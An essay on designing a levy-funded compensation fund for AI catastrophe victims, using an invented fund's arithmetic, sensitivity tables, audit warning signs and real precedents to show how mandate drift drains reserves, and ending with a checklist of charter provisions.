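Before a charter becomes law, a drafter can test it by inventing a fund, widening its mandate and using simple arithmetic to work out how much money would remain for the original purpose when somebody needed it.

Suppose AI developers pay $500 million a year into a fund for victims of AI catastrophes. If no catastrophe happens and the fund earns no interest, it will hold $5 billion after ten years. In year 4, however, the legislature lets the fund pay routine claims too, such as small businesses' losses from mistakes by AI agents. These claims cost $200 million in their first year and then grow by 25 per cent a year:

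*routine claims in year n = $200 million × 1.25ⁿ⁻⁴*

### Thirteen years of an invented fund

Amounts in this table are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Routine claims | Levy left after routine claims | Balance at year end | Balance with the original mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0 | 500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 200 | 300 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
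| 5 | 250 | 250 | 2,050 | 2,500 |
| 6 | 313 | 188 | 2,238 | 3,000 |
| 7 | 391 | 109 | 2,347 | 3,500 |
| 8 | 488 | 12 | 2,359 | 4,000 |
| 9 | 610 | −110 | 2,248 | 4,500 |
| 10 | 763 | −263 | 1,985 | 5,000 |
| 11 | 954 | −454 | 1,532 | 5,500 |
| 12 | 1,192 | −692 | 840 | 6,000 |
| 13 | 1,490 | −990 | −151 | 6,500 |

By the end of year 10, routine claims have used up $3.01 billion, leaving $1.99 billion. If a catastrophe then causes $4 billion of losses, the fund can pay victims only about 50 cents on the dollar. Under its original mandate, it could have paid them in full and had $1 billion left.

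The balance gives little warning because it keeps rising until year 8, when routine claims use almost the whole levy. Claims exceed the levy from year 9, and the money runs out in year 13.

### The same fund with three limits

The drafter can run the same case with different limits in the charter. One version caps routine claims at 10 per cent of the levy, which is $50 million a year. Another ends them after three years. A third does not limit routine claims but pauses the levy whenever the balance reaches $3 billion. The table shows the position at the end of year 10, in billions of dollars.

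| Charter | Balance | After a $4 billion catastrophe | Routine claims paid | Routine claims unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mandate | 5.00 | 1.00 left | 0 | 3.01 |
| Routine claims without limit | 1.99 | 2.01 short | 3.01 | 0 |
| Routine claims capped at 10% of the levy | 4.65 | 0.65 left | 0.35 | 2.66 |
| Routine claims end after three years | 4.24 | 0.24 left | 0.76 | 2.25 |
| $3 billion balance cap, routine claims without limit | 1.99 | 2.01 short | 3.01 | 0 |
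| $3 billion balance cap, original mandate | 3.00 | 1.00 short | 0 | 3.01 |

The 10 per cent cap protects the reserve best, but it sharply reduces payments to routine claimants. If they share the $50 million in proportion to their losses, a shopkeeper who loses $4,000 will receive $1,000 in year 4 and about $260 in year 10. Payments that small might not justify the cost of checking the claims.

If the fund stops paying routine claims after three years, it will pay early claimants in full but give nothing to a shopkeeper with the same loss in year 7, who will reasonably ask why. But paying routine claims for one more year would cost $391 million and leave the fund about $150 million short of the $4 billion it needs.

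The balance cap does not control the mandate here, because routine claims keep the balance below $2.4 billion and the levy never pauses. The cap also would not have removed the surplus that tempted the legislature to widen the mandate, since the fund held only $1.5 billion at the time. With the original mandate, the cap would save developers $2 billion over the ten years but leave catastrophe victims $1 billion short. It would therefore need a further levy, collected after a catastrophe, to cover the shortfall.

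None of these limits increases the total money available. Total unpaid losses in year 10 are lowest under the charter with unlimited routine claims, because it leaves nothing in reserve afterwards. The argument for a limit is that the levy was created for catastrophe victims, so they should have priority.

### Assumptions that drive the result

The growth rate of routine claims matters most, and it is also the figure legislators are least likely to know in year 4. The next table gives the balance after year 10 at different rates, in billions of dollars.

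| Yearly growth in routine claims | No limit | Capped at 10% of the levy | Ended after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.60 | 4.65 | 4.40 |
| 10% | 3.10 | 4.65 | 4.34 |
| 25% | 1.99 | 4.65 | 4.24 |
| 40% | 0.23 | 4.65 | 4.13 |

An error in the forecast can cost the reserve billions of dollars if there is no limit on routine claims, but at most a few hundred million under either limit. Early estimates for compensation funds have often been wrong, so even a legislature that trusts its forecast has reason to set a limit.

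Even with interest of 3 per cent a year, the fund with unlimited routine claims would have about $2.5 billion after year 10, still well short of $4 billion. The timing of the catastrophe can matter more. If it came in year 5, even the original fund would have only $2.5 billion, so the main problem would be a levy that started too late or too low.

The size of the catastrophe is the hardest assumption to defend. California has faced this problem with its Wildfire Fund, which uses money from electricity companies' shareholders and customers to reimburse the companies for large wildfire claims. Estimates of insured losses from the January 2025 Eaton Fire near Los Angeles range from $7 billion to $22.8 billion, according to a draft annual report before the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026). The fund was originally meant to cover about $21 billion in claims, so one fire could exhaust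 it without any change in its mandate.

California therefore reports the fund's "durability", which the California Wildfire Fund (2025) defines as the likelihood of having enough money to pay eligible claims each year over a number of years. A study for the state estimated that the fund would need $36 billion for a 75 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, about twice what a 2025 law made available for new fires. An AI fund could publish a similar figure, but it would have no equivalent of the long record of fires that wildfire models draw on. Publishing results for several sizes of catastrophe would be more honest than publishing a single probability.

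### Six warning signs in the accounts

Once a fund is running, an auditor can look for signs that its mandate is widening, but only if the accounts cover that fund individually and separate core uses from added ones. The U.S. Treasury's *Note 22. Funds from Dedicated Collections* (2026) would not be enough, because it gives Social Security and Medicare their own columns but combines all smaller dedicated funds into a single column.

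| Sign | Calculation | Invented fund in year 6 | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core share | (Levy − spending on added uses) ÷ levy | 37.5%, down from 100% in year 3 | A short programme is about to end |
| Levy growth from added uses | Rise in the cost of added uses ÷ rise in the levy | None, because the levy is fixed | Payers asked for the new service |
| Claims by category | Growth in the number of claims and in the average payment | Cost of routine claims up 25% | More people have suffered the same harm |
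| Transfers out | (Cash sent to other bodies + their bills) ÷ all money leaving the fund | None | Another body does core work more cheaply |
| Borrowing | Debt ÷ levy left each year after claims | None | A catastrophe came early |
| Categories added without a vote | Payments in those categories ÷ all payments | None, because the legislature voted | An official settled a doubtful case |

Only two of the six signs appear in year 6, because the legislature widened the mandate openly and kept the levy fixed. An auditor who checked only borrowing and transfers would miss the problem.

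The **core share** of a fund that spends its income every year is its core spending divided by its total spending. New York's insurance assessment had a core share of about 30 per cent in 2010, if the insurers were right that other agencies' programmes took 70 per cent. A catastrophe fund spends nothing on its core purpose in a year without a catastrophe, so the calculation in the table counts money saved for future victims as a core use.

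A charter could require a new vote on added uses when the core share falls below 50 per cent. In the invented fund, that would happen in year 6, two years before the balance peaks. If the legislature then ended routine claims, the fund would have $4.24 billion after year 10, the same as if the charter had ended them after three years.

A fund can have a high core share and still spend its money poorly. US national parks once had to spend 80 per cent of certain fees at the park that collected them. GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2008) explains that some popular parks ended up with more than they needed for priority work, while other parks had a backlog.

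**Levy growth** is most useful as a sign of drift when developers pay a share of the fund's budget. If the invented fund billed them for routine claims on top of the $500 million, their total bill would rise from $500 million in year 3 to $1.26 billion in year 10, entirely because of added uses. The increase might not show in the levy rate if developers' revenue grew faster than the bill.

Someone still has to decide which costs are core, and people may reasonably disagree. After September 2001, US customs officers paid more attention to security when they processed imports. Their agency considered ship and container inspections part of that processing, but the law did not let the import fee cover them. GAO saw a case for using general revenue if the work mainly protected national security. An AI fund could face the same dispute over protecting a model from theft, which might count as AI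 safety or as ordinary business security. An outside auditor should classify the spending, because an agency that keeps its fees may have a reason to overstate the cost of the work those fees cover.

The auditor also needs a suitable test for spending. The New Zealand Auditor-General's *Setting and administering fees and levies for cost recovery* (2021) describes how part of aircrew licence fees paid for research into pilot training. A parliamentary committee objected that current pilots would not benefit from the research. Asking whether payers benefit suits a fee for a service, but it would rule out most AI safety research, which mainly benefits people other than developers. For an AI levy, it makes more sense to ask whether the spending reduces or compensates for a risk that the payers create.

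The 25 per cent growth in routine claims could, for example, combine a 15 per cent rise in the number of claims with a rise of about 9 per cent in the average payment. More claims could mean that AI agents are doing more harm, or that more people have heard about the fund. If average payments rise but the losses behind them do not, officials have probably become more generous. The accounts should therefore show average losses and approval rates as well as payments.

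**Transfers out.** Another agency may properly bill a fund for shared offices, computer systems or managers. The New Zealand Auditor-General suggests dividing such costs by measures such as floor space or the share of managers' time. A bill that rises when neither has changed deserves an explanation. Keeping separate accounts for levies under different laws also helps, because a pooled account can look balanced while one group of payers subsidises another.

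The purpose of a loan matters more than its size. If a $4 billion catastrophe struck in year 5, the original fund would have to borrow $1.5 billion, but three years of the levy would repay the loan. The fund with unlimited routine claims would borrow only $151 million in year 13, but it would need another $1.36 billion the next year and have no money to repay either loan.

Debt can also build up for reasons other than a wider mandate. The black lung fund's debt came partly from falling coal production. Federal flood insurance still owed the Treasury $20.5 billion after Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt, and GAO points to premiums that do not reflect the full risk of loss.

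The number of **categories added without a vote** comes closest to measuring mandate drift, but a simple count can mislead. The number of US pesticide registration fee categories roughly doubled between 2004 and 2015, according to GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2015). Congress approved the changes when it renewed the law, and the new categories set charges for different kinds of application rather than creating new uses for the money. The auditor should count only new uses and measure how much money each one receives.

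### Reading the balance and acting on the signs

A rise or fall in a fund's balance is easy to see but is not a reliable sign of drift. GAO reports that the US Crime Victims Fund had $16.6 billion by September 2018 because Congress had often capped its spending. The reserve behind federal mortgage insurance fell from about $21 billion in 2007 to $3.3 billion in 2012 because, according to GAO's *Budget Issues* (2013), a housing crisis raised expected claims. GAO recommends looking at several years of balances and asking whether the programme has taken on new responsibilities.

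A projection of a fund's reserve is more useful than its current balance if the projection looks far enough ahead. California's Wildfire Fund must report any plan for winding up if its administrator expects the money to run out within three years. In the invented fund, a three-year warning would come at the end of year 10, when the fund had less than half of the money needed for a $4 billion catastrophe. An AI fund should have to act when it expects its reserve to fall below what its core purpose needs.

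California took another useful precaution in its 2025 law, which put the money for earlier and later fires into separate accounts so that claims from the Eaton Fire cannot use up what the state has set aside for the next disaster.

Audits can take staff time away from other work. When US customs officers had to record their time so that the agency could charge it to the right fees, some people worried that this left less time for inspections. A small AI fund should therefore use a few broad categories. Required reviews are also easy to neglect. In a 2011 survey that GAO cites, 24 federal agencies reported reviewing only about 46 per cent of their 3,666 fees, although the law calls for a review every two years.

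### A checklist for the charter

Legislators who want to control these matters have to settle them in the charter. Some US laws leave nearly all decisions about a fee's design to the agency that charges it, according to a draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS 2023).

Some of the provisions below have working precedents. The rule against substitution, for example, resembles one for the fees that drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency must refund those fees unless Congress also provides a minimum amount of other money. A similar rule covers pesticide fees, but Congress has sometimes waived it.

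The figures are starting points. A research fund will not need rules on presumptions, and an oversight office needs only a small reserve. The US Department of Agriculture proposed a reserve of 90 days of operating costs for its border inspection fees. The trigger for a vote here is a core share of 85 per cent instead of 50 because the charter also caps added uses at 10 per cent. A core share below 90 per cent would mean the cap had failed or officials had labelled an added use as core.

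| Draft provision | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| "The fund shall pay only for the uses listed here. A use that merely supports a listed use does not qualify." | A vague purpose that can justify almost any spending |
| "A definition taken from another law keeps the meaning it had when this charter took effect." | A change to another law that alters whom the fund pays |
| "Officials may presume the cause of a loss only for claims below $10,000. The schedule lists the evidence that defeats the presumption." | Approvals that no evidence can overturn |
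| "Added uses may not take more than 10 per cent of the levy in any year." | A small addition that grows until it consumes the levy |
| "Each added use ends three years after its first payment unless the legislature renews it in a separate vote. Any levy increase that paid for it ends on the same day." | Temporary programmes that become permanent, and charges that outlast them |
| "An interpretation expected to cost more than $5 million a year needs six of the board's nine votes. It lapses after three years unless the legislature confirms it." | Officials who widen the mandate without changing its wording |
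| "The levy pauses when the balance reaches the actuary's published target. Investment income may pay only for core uses." | A surplus, or the interest on it, that attracts new claims |
| "No other public body may receive the fund's money or bill the fund, except for listed work at a published cost." | A government that charges its other programmes to the fund |
| "If the government spends less of its own money on this work than in the base year, the levy falls by the same amount." | Levy money that replaces general funding |
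| "The fund shall pay core claims first. If money runs short, added uses take the first cut." | Catastrophe victims who lose out to routine claimants |
| "The fund may borrow only for core claims, and must first publish who will repay the loan and by when." | Debts that taxpayers inherit |
| "The levy and the duties it pays for end on the same date. The fund shall still pay valid claims from earlier incidents." | Work that continues without its levy, or victims who miss out because harm appears late |
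| "Payers may hold no more than three of the nine board seats and may not vote on claims or grants." | Payers who narrow the mandate to save money |
| "Payers and organisations representing likely claimants may each ask a court to enforce this charter." | Rules that nobody has both the right and a reason to enforce |
| "An outside auditor shall publish the six warning signs within 90 days of each year's end. If the core share is below 85 per cent, the legislature shall vote within six months on whether to keep the added uses." | Drift that nobody measures, or that an auditor reports and nobody acts on |
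| "Every five years, reviewers shall report which serious losses the fund excludes and what it would cost to cover them." | A mandate too narrow to help the people it was meant for |
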